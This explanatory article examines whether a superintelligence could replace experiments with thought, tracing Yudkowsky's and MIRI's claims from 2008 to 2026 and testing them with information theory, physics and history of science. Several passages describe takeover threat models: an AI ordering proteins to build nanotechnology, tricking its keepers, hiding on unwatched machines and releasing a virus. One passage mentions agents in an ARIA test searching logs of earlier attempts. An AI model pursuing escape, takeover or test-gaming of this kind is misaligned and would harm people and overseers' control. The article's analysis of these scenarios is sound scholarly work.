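# Yudkowsky and MIRI on whether a superintelligence could replace experiments with thought

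## What Yudkowsky and MIRI claim, from 2008 to the present

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. Since 2008 he has argued that a superintelligence would need far less data and laboratory time than human scientists do. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, shares this view. In 2025 the two published the bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building a superintelligence would kill everyone.

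The book defines a superintelligence as an AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task, a definition quoted in Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's statement of its own position, uses a slightly stricter definition that requires a substantial lead over humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. No such system exists yet. The usual account of how one might arise is the "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could improve itself or design a better machine, and each gain would speed the next.

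### Three separate claims

Yudkowsky's argument about experiments combines three claims that people tend to accept or reject together. The first is that a superintelligence could work out a great deal about the world from very few observations. (How much a learner gets out of a given amount of data is called its sample efficiency.) The second is that hard thinking could replace much of the time that scientists spend on experiments. The third, which Yudkowsky has long held, is that a mind able to predict how proteins fold could gain physical power by ordering custom proteins by mail and using them to start building molecular nanotechnology, which means atomically precise machines that can build other things, possibly including copies of themselves.

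Each of these claims could be true without the others. A mind that draws every possible inference from its data may still have to wait to learn how a new drug affects the liver after five years, if those data leave the question open. Conversely, a laboratory that replaces one slow, careful test with ten thousand quick, sloppy ones run in parallel saves months by using more data.

Neither of these claims implies the one about nanotechnology. Machines of the kind Yudkowsky describes might be impossible or slow to build, and a very quick learner would then only find that out sooner. And if proteins did turn out to offer an easy way to build such machines, a patient human team could do it by trial and error. So evidence for one claim, such as AI's success at predicting protein shapes, does not automatically support the other two.

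### The texts in order

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story in which a world full of Einsteins decodes a very slow video from dim-witted aliens and outwits them. Yudkowsky wrote it to argue against people who hear that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data and assume that the limit is near what humans already manage. The story combines all three claims. Its heroes infer alien physics from a handful of frames, do their thinking while the aliens barely move, and finally trick an alien into mixing the ingredients for nanomachines. It also contains his boldest claim about data, that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

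The tone changes completely in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In its announcement, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, MIRI presented the 93-page report as an explanation of an open problem in its research programme. The problem is whether an AI that uses its intelligence to make itself smarter would gain enough to keep improving. Yudkowsky sketches three answers, which he calls a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion, and mentions mail-order proteins only in the last. He warns that any such concrete story adds many assumptions.

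The 2013 report argues both sides of whether an AI would have to wait on the physical world. Yudkowsky finds it "very plausible" that an AI without nanotechnology would be instrument-limited (he says "sensorimotor bounded"), meaning held back by the speed of its sensors, tools and experiments rather than its thinking. He guesses that the total time lost this way "may not seem very large from outside". He thinks nanotechnology would probably follow soon if pure thought can solve protein structure prediction, the task of working out a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids.

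In 2022 Yudkowsky published a numbered list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone, which omits most of these hedges and makes a much stronger claim than the 2013 report supports. He introduced it as a poorly organised set of rants for people who already knew the basics, which partly explains its manner. He grants that there are theoretical limits to learning from evidence but places them very high. In his view, a powerful enough mind with a reasonable connection to the outside world would not find it hard to stop depending on human infrastructure. He uses nanotechnology as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this and perhaps something better that no human has thought of.

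The parable stayed in use. Transcripts of Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and of the follow-up question session both link to *That Alien Message*. An animated version appeared in September 2024, with a script that Arthur Frost adapted and Yudkowsky reviewed. The script drops the webcam and the falling apple. It keeps the limit on inference, under which each bit can at most halve one's uncertainty, and states an assumption that the original leaves mostly implicit: the data must follow some mathematical regularity, and simple patterns must be likelier than complicated ones. One commenter objected that the story's humans have a universe of computers and laboratories to themselves, while an AI has only what people give it. The objection is fair, because the parable does not show that thought can replace experiments when its heroes can run as many of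 their own as they like.

The fullest discussion since 2013 of waiting for experimental results is in the online supplement to the 2025 book, on a page headed *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The page concedes that minds that think a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, and that they "must occasionally wait for experimental results to come back". It then lists ways to shorten the wait and concludes that the constraint is "likely to be a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". Kraus reports that in the book itself, the superintelligence does run experiments and uses the first ones to build faster laboratories.

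The table adds one thing the texts never set side by side, the speed of thought that each of them imagines.

| Text | On data and waiting | Speed of thought relative to the slower side | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *That Alien Message* (2008) | Human science comes nowhere near the limit of what data can reveal | About 60 billion times | Bold, in fiction |
| Yudkowsky (2013) | Some waiting is very plausible, though perhaps not much in calendar time | About 1.8 million times | Hedged and conditional |
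| The 2022 list | Limits on learning exist but seem very high | – | Flat assertion |
| Frost (2024) | As in 2008, without the falling apple | About 3 billion times | Fiction, somewhat milder |
| Book supplement (2025) | Fast minds must sometimes wait, less than one would expect | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Confident, with a concession |

The larger figures come from dividing one time span by another. In the 2008 story, half a billion years pass for the humans during three alien days; in the 2024 script, a million years fit into about three hours. The 2013 figure comes from a joke in a footnote, where an AI complains that its four-day conquest of the world included twenty thousand subjective years of waiting for proteins. None of these figures is a forecast, but the gap between the 2008 story and the 2025 supplement matters to anyone who takes the story as a guide. At the supplement's speeds,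 three days contain between eight and eighty-two years of thought. Many minds could share the work, but that is still far less than half a billion years.

In other recent writing, MIRI uses protein folding to support the view that AI progress does not stop at human level, a more modest claim than that protein folding could lead to nanotechnology. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a repost of the institute's statement, cites protein structure prediction and board games as fields where AI spent little or no time at the level of the best humans before passing them.

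In 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares turned to events in software. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies. Soares spoke more directly about pace in a podcast interview that Gioino (2026) reported that October in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. The fictional AI in the book hides on unwatched machines and eventually releases a virus, but Soares thinks a real escaped AI would probably be quicker. He also compared his confidence to that of a chess player who faces the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen and is sure of losing, but less sure which piece will deliver mate.

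The position has gained detail more than it has softened. The 2025 concession about waiting looks like a retreat when compared with the 2022 list, but Yudkowsky had already granted much the same in 2013. The examples have changed more. The animation leaves out the falling apple, and in the book's story the AI starts a pandemic first and invents its microscopic factories only after it has improved itself into a true superintelligence. Soares's chess comparison suggests that such changes matter little to the two men because they are more confident of the outcome than of any particular route to it. This also makes their view harder to test, because they would still be confident of the outcome if the nanotechnology route failed.

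Some popular versions of the claim go further than Yudkowsky and MIRI do. Neither says that a mind could learn about the world with no data. The 2008 parable and the 2022 list both state that a single bit of evidence cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Nor do Yudkowsky and MIRI attribute the powers of a superintelligence to present AI systems. The supplement mentions modern AIs that learn to pilot robots, sometimes in pure simulation, but as a small example of how thinking can make a test unnecessary.

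### Why a weak brake would matter

Yudkowsky cares about the pace of experiments because it would affect how fast an intelligence explosion proceeds. In his 2013 report, he explains this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, though he says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, is above one, and dies out if it is below one. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged with a delay. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons allowed. If the prompt neutrons, those released without delay, had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every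 tenth of a second, and nobody could have pushed the neutron-absorbing rod back in quickly enough to stop it.

Yudkowsky suggests that the need to build new sensors and tools might slow a self-improving AI as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. If it does, the AI can grow only as fast as laboratory work allows, and people have a chance to intervene. But if the AI can avoid most of the waiting by thinking, its growth depends on computing speed. He asks at what point events would move too fast for governments, which need weeks or months to respond, and then for individuals, who need minutes or seconds.

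The lack of time means there is no second try. The 2022 list calls this the "first critical try" problem, because the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everybody, its goals must already be safe. No one would survive to correct a mistake. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith 2024) ties one version of the idea to the first moment, if there is one, when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A superintelligence that needed years of laboratory work to reach that moment would depend on human suppliers the whole time, and people might notice and stop it. But slowness would not guarantee that they noticed. In the book's story, the plague lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI.

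Kraus has another reason to doubt the premise. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to stop. Without that break, people could learn something from each generation of systems about the next. A later post, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends the idea by analogy with space probes. Engineers had flown earlier probes, knew the laws of physics and could test the Mars Observer in a vacuum chamber, but the mission still failed. In the comments, one of Yudkowsky's defenders complains that critics keep accusing Yudkowsky of denying that people can learn from experiments. The 2022 list does allow for such learning on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will still hold for stronger ones.

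The book supplement also cites space probes as proof that engineers who cannot run many experiments can compensate with careful design, and offers this as a reason to expect the same of a superintelligence. But if novel machines tend to fail on their first use even when the physics is well understood, that should also be a problem for an AI whose plan rests on a design that works the first time it is built. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would be a far better engineer than the people who built the Mars Observer. He could also reply that a failed batch of proteins might delay it by only a few days, whereas people who fail at the critical try lose everything. The second reply is stronger, but it relies on the AI having several attempts, each of which takes laboratory time.

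## How much a mind could infer from very little data

### A message of four million bits

Yudkowsky set *That Alien Message* in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to change, about one every second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People treat each change as one bit. Within five hours they notice that the sequence roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, so they lay it out as a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. A full grid has 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, and takes seven weeks to arrive. The next grid comes ten years later.

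The physicists use the gap to think, and two theories of the first grid survive. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the physicists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

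The first 128 bits of the second grid, which take about two minutes to arrive, settle the question. The objects have moved slightly, as the projection theory allows, and none of the leading automaton theories fits. The third grid shows that the objects are accelerating, which requires a major revision of the equations. The fourth adds little, because changes in acceleration do not matter, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. By then humanity has received 2.6 megabytes over forty years.

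Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. It might still favor Newtonian mechanics, but general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, would be "under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

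### What one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky was right in 2008 that one more bit "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half" of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0. The bit is a 1 with probability *p*, which eliminates 1 − *p*, and a 0 with probability 1 − *p*, which eliminates *p*. The expected amount eliminated is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. In information-theoretic terms, a binary observation lowers expected uncertainty by at most one bit.

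An observation can provide much more information than its expected amount. If a mind gives a 1 only one chance in a thousand and a 1 turns up, that eliminates 99.9% of the probability and provides about ten bits. The mind expects such surprises to be rare, so the expected information is only about 0.011 bits.

*AGI Ruin*, the 2022 list that MIRI hosts in an edited version, says that each bit that was not fully predictable "can eliminate at most half the probability mass", but omits that this limit holds only on average. The claim as written is wrong for a single binary digit, though it is true by definition if "bit" means a unit of information. The error hardly hurts Yudkowsky's case, since it understates how much one lucky observation can rule out.

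Each well-chosen bit can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so twenty can single out one in a million. A single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has more than seven million bits, but most of them are redundant or irrelevant to the question. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which reveals hardly more than a toy camera would. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with.

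### The ideal learner and its price

Yudkowsky takes his upper limit from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the method drops every program whose output does not match and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

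If the true source is a program *K* bits long, the method assigns the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−*K*), because that program alone contributes that much. Each time the method gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability it assigns to the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most *K* times, however long the data go on. The ideal learner would therefore mispredict at most 300 bits in a world that a 300-bit program could generate. For sources with some randomness, a related theorem caps the total expected squared error at about 0.35*K*.

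But the guarantee covers the learner's predictions, not whether it finds the true theory. Two programs that agree on all the data so far keep their original relative weights. Program length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount. Enough data will outweigh that difference, but three frames of video may not be enough.

The method is also impossible to carry out, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify all of them. Even trying only the programs of exactly 300 bits would take 2^300 runs, or about 10^90, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. In Yudkowsky's story, the stars deliver 300 bits in five minutes. That is enough in principle to pick out one such program, but no physical computer could find it by trying them all.

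No sensible mind would try every possible program. Newton did not, and a superintelligence would presumably find better shortcuts than his. How good shortcuts can get is an open question, and some problems seem to have none. For example, a long file of zeros encrypted with a secret key has a very short description and contains enough information to identify the key, yet good ciphers stay secure because nobody can do the search. Yudkowsky is more cautious than his example of the falling apple suggests. He says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently. Solomonoff induction shows that far more can be inferred from data than human scientists infer, but not how much more a real machine could infer.

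### Three frames of a falling apple

The apple is simple enough to work out. At 30 frames a second, the frames are 1/30 of a second apart. If the apple's heights in three successive frames are *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, its initial speed cancels out of the second difference, and the size of what remains is

|*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁| = *g* × (1/30)² ≈ 9.8/900 metres ≈ 1.1 centimetres.

A viewer who knows the scale of the picture and the time between frames could calculate the acceleration *g* to within about 10% if the camera fixes each position to within half a millimetre. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the viewer needs a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant. In the story, too, the physicists have to wait for the fourth grid to learn that higher derivatives do not matter.

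Three frames of a falling apple could not distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory. Over a fall of one metre, the relativistic corrections are of order *gh*/*c*², or about 10^(−16). They would shift the apple by less than a tenth of the width of a proton, so both theories predict the same pixels. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after an observation equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that observation. Here that ratio is 1, so the frames leave general relativity as plausible relative to Newton's theory as it was before, and any support for it over Newton's theory must come from the prior.

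In 2023 titotal published a long critique of the passage, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* It argues against a strong reading, in which the machine would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list and give Einstein's theory a fairly high probability. titotal grants that the first few frames would rule out a vast number of possible worlds, and that a clever mind could probably infer solid objects in three dimensions from two frames. But titotal argues that the returns then diminish quickly, so that frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

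The video also shows no sign that masses attract each other. Two apples fall side by side without visibly moving closer together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their mutual attraction would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds, while a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation does not divide the force by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect either distance.) To explain the fall by Newton's law, the machine would have to imagine an unseen body some 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. It also could not check that gravity weakens with distance, because *g* changes by only about three parts in ten million over a metre near the ground. Simpler explanations would fit the video, such as the ground pulling on everything equally or the camera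 being aboard an accelerating spaceship.

The spaceship is an awkward example for a critic to choose, because Einstein's path to general relativity began with the thought that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. A superintelligence weighing those two explanations would be starting from the same point. But that thought leads to general relativity only if all objects fall with the same acceleration, which watching one apple fall cannot establish.

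In the best reply in the comments, one commenter pointed out that titotal treats Newton's theory as the default, so that Einstein's needs evidence from Mercury or an eclipse to replace it. To a mind used to curved geometry, Einstein's equations might be just as short. The commenter added that physicists judge a law's simplicity by its equations and not by the program that solves them, so code that simulates an apple with little computation is a poor guide to which laws are simple. titotal conceded that general relativity may well have been the simplest account of everything Einstein knew, including electromagnetism and the constant speed of light. A mind that has seen only three frames would not have that knowledge. The same commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim and remarked that Yudkowsky sometimes makes stronger claims than his argument needs.

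Others argued that a mind could simulate many possible laws and keep those that lead to chemistry, apples and people with cameras, which would rule out a purely Newtonian world. titotal had anticipated this argument by using computer graphics for the apple and the grass in the critique, and neither theory of gravity went into making them. The amount of computation is another problem, since the machine would have to start from bare equations and simulate everything up to orchards. A complete hypothesis must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the law, so a preference for short programs might favour a stranger law if the whole program for producing the pixels were shorter.

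Defenders can also point to Yudkowsky's wording. He said only that the machine would consider general relativity, and that it might still favor Newtonian mechanics. Read this way, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, but it no longer depends on the apple, because Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis before it receives any data. The claim is interesting only if three frames make general relativity a serious contender, and by the calculation above, they cannot provide evidence favoring it over Newtonian mechanics.

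### Messages that people have decoded

The story is not evidence that such decoding works, because Yudkowsky chose the ending. He made the true physics one of the two theories his physicists already favoured. People have tried the exercise for real, though.

*Contest: An Alien Message*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022, responded directly to doubts about the story. The organiser published a file of 2,095 numbers, about a thirtieth the size of one grid, and gave readers two weeks to find the process that produced it. They found it in two days. One participant recognised the encoding, others found patterns, and a user called harfe wrote a short program that reproduced the file exactly. The program starts from three numbers (1.3, 2.1 and −0.5) and builds the rest by halving, multiplying and subtracting earlier ones.

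The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle too easy, because the numbers were in a standard computer format and the file recorded every step of the process, whereas a camera records only a small part of what happens around it. A harder sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program of similar length, whose author said they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one". No solution had appeared on its page by May 2024. Programs of about the same length can evidently differ enormously in how hard they are to find.

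Other tests have had similar results. In 2016, solvers of a mock message had to work out, among other things, its senders' height and lifespan, and the Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016) listed 66 people or teams who cracked it in under six weeks. In 2023, a European spacecraft at Mars transmitted a simulated alien signal as part of an art project. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), an online community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw signal in ten days, but it took another year before a father and daughter recognised it as a picture of five amino acids, and its meaning is still unresolved.

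These results support the milder half of the story, in which people find hidden structure in small amounts of strange data. But the senders were human and wanted their puzzles solved, while nobody designed the light from a falling apple to teach physics.

### Einstein's eight years

MIRI's main example from real science is Einstein. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, MIRI argues that general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, and that this delay held up no real progress because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right.

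Einstein presented the finished theory in November 1915, and British astronomers tested it at the eclipse of 29 May 1919, three and a half years later. The figure of eight years is correct only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction of how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. That prediction was about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), half the correct value. Einstein had not yet realised that space itself is curved, which doubles the effect. In 1915 he corrected the prediction to about 1.75 arcseconds.

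So in the example MIRI chose, Einstein's published figure was wrong for four years. In 1914 the German astronomer Erwin Freundlich led an expedition to Crimea to photograph an eclipse. Good photographs would have contradicted the figure, but war broke out and Russia interned the party.

The later history supports MIRI more. Einstein found the mistake by thinking, with help from old data, before anyone had measured the deflection. Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. A 1913 draft of Einstein's theory accounted for only 18 of them. The 1915 version gave the full 43, with no constant he could have adjusted to make it fit. This decisive observation had been in the records for decades, and MIRI is right that it should have counted for a great deal.

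The eclipse measurements also matched the theory less precisely than MIRI says. The two main results were 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, one above the prediction and one below it. Blurred plates from a third telescope gave about 0.9, close to the abandoned 1911 value, and the astronomers set them aside. Anyone who already trusted the Mercury result had good reason to think the astronomers were right to exclude those plates.

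MIRI also says that Einstein worked from very little data. He used few numbers, but people had worked hard to get them. The Mercury figure drew on observations going back to the seventeenth century. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had used a delicate balance to show that different materials fall at the same rate to within a few parts in a hundred million, and the evidence for a constant speed of light came from decades of work on electricity and optics. Einstein's success shows that a great mind can get far with a few well-chosen results, but it is much weaker evidence about what such a mind could infer from footage that nobody chose for the purpose.

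### What present AI systems get from their data

In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also starts from the scarcity of Einstein's data but is pessimistic about AI. He argues that Einstein had too few observations to generalise from and so must have leapt to a new explanation, and that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) are structurally incapable of such leaps. A follower of Solomonoff would answer that no leap is necessary because the right hypothesis is on the list from the start, but this helps only a mind that has enough computing power to search the list.

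Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this directly by training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) describes several such attempts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. In one, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave it experimental puzzles of the period and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed, producing plausible period prose with little sign of understanding.

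It is hard to keep later information out of such models. Nick Levine and colleagues built one on text from before 1931, and 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents can be misdated or mixed up in scanning. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version in which a committee picks a past breakthrough that the system's makers do not know in advance. AI agents can also find leaks themselves. When the British research agency ARIA (2026) asked agents to work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds, some searched the logs of earlier attempts.

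Motion data give a cleaner test because textbook physics can't leak into them. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues fed a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law. As 张 recounts, the model learned something, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. Older and much smaller programs had done better on simpler problems. According to BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?*, a program at Cornell University recovered Newton's second law from a swinging pendulum in 2009, and one at MIT worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from a bouncing ball in 2018. Those programs searched for compact formulas, so they favored simple laws by design. Training a model only to predict the next position does less to favor one law that covers every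 system. This fits the lesson of the apple, that the choice between theories depends on the prior when the data don't settle it.

Present models also need a great deal of data. Hla's pre-1900 model learned from 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. Levine's model, Talkie, learned from 260 billion, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million in twenty years. At three words to four tokens, Hla's model had about 75 times as much text as that person, and Talkie nearly 900 times. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, had about 50,000 times as much. The comparison is rough and somewhat biased against the models, because people also learn from sight and touch, and evolution has shaped their brains in advance.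 Trained models can also learn some new tasks from a few examples.

None of this refutes a claim about superintelligence. The gap slightly supports Yudkowsky's view, because the human brain shows that a physical system can learn language from far less text than today's models use. Hla's and Levine's models are small by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. But the tests don't support the idea that AI already infers deep laws from very little data.

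In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 张 quotes Mullainathan calling this a genuine conceptual advance. But mathematics doesn't require observations of the physical world, so results like this are better evidence of how far thought can go unaided than of how little data a mind needs to understand that world.

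## How far thinking can replace waiting for experiments

### Which sciences a faster mind would speed up

Mathematics was also one of Yudkowsky's examples in 2013, when he asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* what a mind gains by thinking faster than people do. He starts by arguing that time is useful because it lets events happen one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity, and Intel does not get new generations of chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. Computers contain a huge amount of time in this sense. If people had talked without a pause for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 performed a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day.

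Faster thinking helps less when the next step depends on something outside the computer. Yudkowsky grants that tools for sensing and handling the world have improved more slowly than computers, so very quick researchers might spend most of their time waiting for clumsy robot hands. Particle physicists already wait years for accelerators. Astronomers compete for telescope time, and he says that thinking twice as fast would only make them more frustrated. He puts theoretical mathematics at the other extreme, where the pace depends on little besides the researchers' own thinking.

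He then argues that instruments are slow partly because people are. Researchers' brains can't be sped up, so there has been little point in building instruments that outpace them. If instruments became the scarce resource, more money would be spent on them. As evidence that instruments are not yet the scarce resource in most fields, he notes that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which would be unthinkable at a particle accelerator.

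The argument from closing time directly supports only a modest gain. A laboratory that opens for 40 hours a week is empty for the other 128. If its instruments are busy whenever it is open, working around the clock would multiply its output by 4.2. The gain would be larger if the instruments also sit idle during the day while people think. It could be smaller because some work already continues when the laboratory is empty. Cells keep growing in the incubator overnight, and a three-day culture takes three days even if people work around the clock.

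Yudkowsky also raises the objection behind his comparison with delayed neutrons, that building an instrument takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. He replies partly that protein structure prediction offers a way past slow instruments, and partly that the modern world already has a lot of equipment and data. A superintelligence dropped into the thirteenth century might need a while to make advanced tools, but today it would find protein synthesis, cameras that resolve a trillionth of a second and vast stores of data. He compares it to an entire fast-thinking civilisation in a box with slow internet access, rather than a blind spirit in a locked box. This civilisation would draw every inference it could from its data and look for the quickest route to faster ways of acting on the physical world.

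His guess that the wait might not look very long from outside is based on this image. The image conveys how hard such an AI would work to shorten the wait, but not how many exchanges with the outside world it would need, and the length of the wait depends on that number. Yudkowsky mentions laboratories that deliver custom protein fragments in 72 hours. At that rate, ten rounds of ordering and testing would take a month, and a hundred would take ten months.

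### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

MIRI offers a simple model in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* A shopper spends three hours on a trip, two of them travelling on horseback. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, so the trip takes 1.2 hours and is 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle could make the trip more than three times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the time can speed up by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

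1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This rule makes a thousandfold gain hard to achieve. A ten-year project can finish a thousand times faster only if all the waiting that thought cannot remove fits into less than four days.

MIRI replies that the analogy is too pessimistic, because a good enough mind can also shorten the hour in the shop. It lists six ways to do so, which affect the experiments in quite different ways.

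| MIRI's suggestion | Effect | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in earlier observations | Removes an experiment | Nothing outside, if the data settle the question |
| Find a faster test that is as reliable | Speeds it up | Showing that the fast test is as reliable |
| Run many quick, rough tests in parallel | Speeds it up, at the price of more tests | One round of rough tests |
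| Combine many tests and untangle the results | Rearranges them into fewer runs | One round at full length |
| Build devices that test faster | Speeds up later experiments | Building the device and making it work |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | Removes a test or moves it into use | Building the more complicated thing |

MIRI's example of the first method is robots that learn to move in simulation. Somebody had to measure friction and motor strength to write the simulator, but after that each simulated fall replaces a real one. Living things are much harder to simulate. A human cell has about 10^14 atoms, and a standard simulation advances in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. At 100 operations per atom per step, simulating one second of a cell's life would take about 160,000 years on a computer that does 10^18 operations a second. A superintelligence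 would surely use coarser models, but it would have to check them against real cells.

Faster tests can mislead when they measure a stand-in for the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would help them live longer. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo, which only the slower test could reveal. The same problem comes up in *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant grants that a superintelligence could not run long human trials in the usual way, but expects it to learn a lot from trillions of miniature laboratory tests and from short-lived worms. It might, but someone would still have to find out whether people age as the worms do.

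Running tests in parallel works well against random error. Averaging *n* independent tests shrinks the error by a factor of the square root of *n*, so a hundred rough tests can match one that is ten times more precise, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the tests share. Pooling samples can also reduce the number of tests needed. If exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, experimenters can number the samples in binary and mix ten pools, one for each binary digit, each containing the samples that have a 1 in that place. The ten results, read as 1 for contaminated and 0 for clean, give the number of the contaminated sample. This replaces 1,000 tests with ten, though each test still takes as long as before.

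MIRI imagines getting faster devices by having the AI order a single bacterium that can make every drug the AI would try, and perhaps another that takes instructions by radio. These would avoid shipping and human handling. But they would be new organisms, and getting new organisms to work usually takes many experiments.

Satellite navigation is a good example of the last method. A test satellite launched in 1977 carried an atomic clock with a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days and found that the clock gained some 38 microseconds a day, within 1% of the prediction. The switch let them build and launch the satellite before settling whether the clock needed the correction, but they still ran the experiment. MIRI tells this story slightly wrong, saying that engineers gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's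 theory and one that did not.

MIRI's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which it says finished two years early and $300 million below its $3 billion budget. Both figures are correct. The project began in October 1990 with a 15-year plan, ended in April 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. MIRI's claim that most of the genome was mapped in the last two years is misleading. The scientists announced a draft of most of it in June 2000, almost three years before the end, and spent much of the remaining time closing gaps and correcting errors.

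The Human Genome Project finished in twelve and a half years instead of the planned fifteen, a speed-up of 1.2 times. That figure understates what better methods achieved, because the plan already assumed that machines would improve. By 2000 the sequencing centres were running day and night, so by Yudkowsky's test their instruments were limiting their speed. People had shortened the wait for most of the genome, but about 8% stayed unread until 2022 because it required machines that could read much longer stretches of DNA.

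### Asking questions instead of watching

Yudkowsky notes in a footnote to the 2013 report that, in some basic models of learning, a learner that can ask its own questions learns at a fundamentally different rate from one that sees only the answers to questions already asked.

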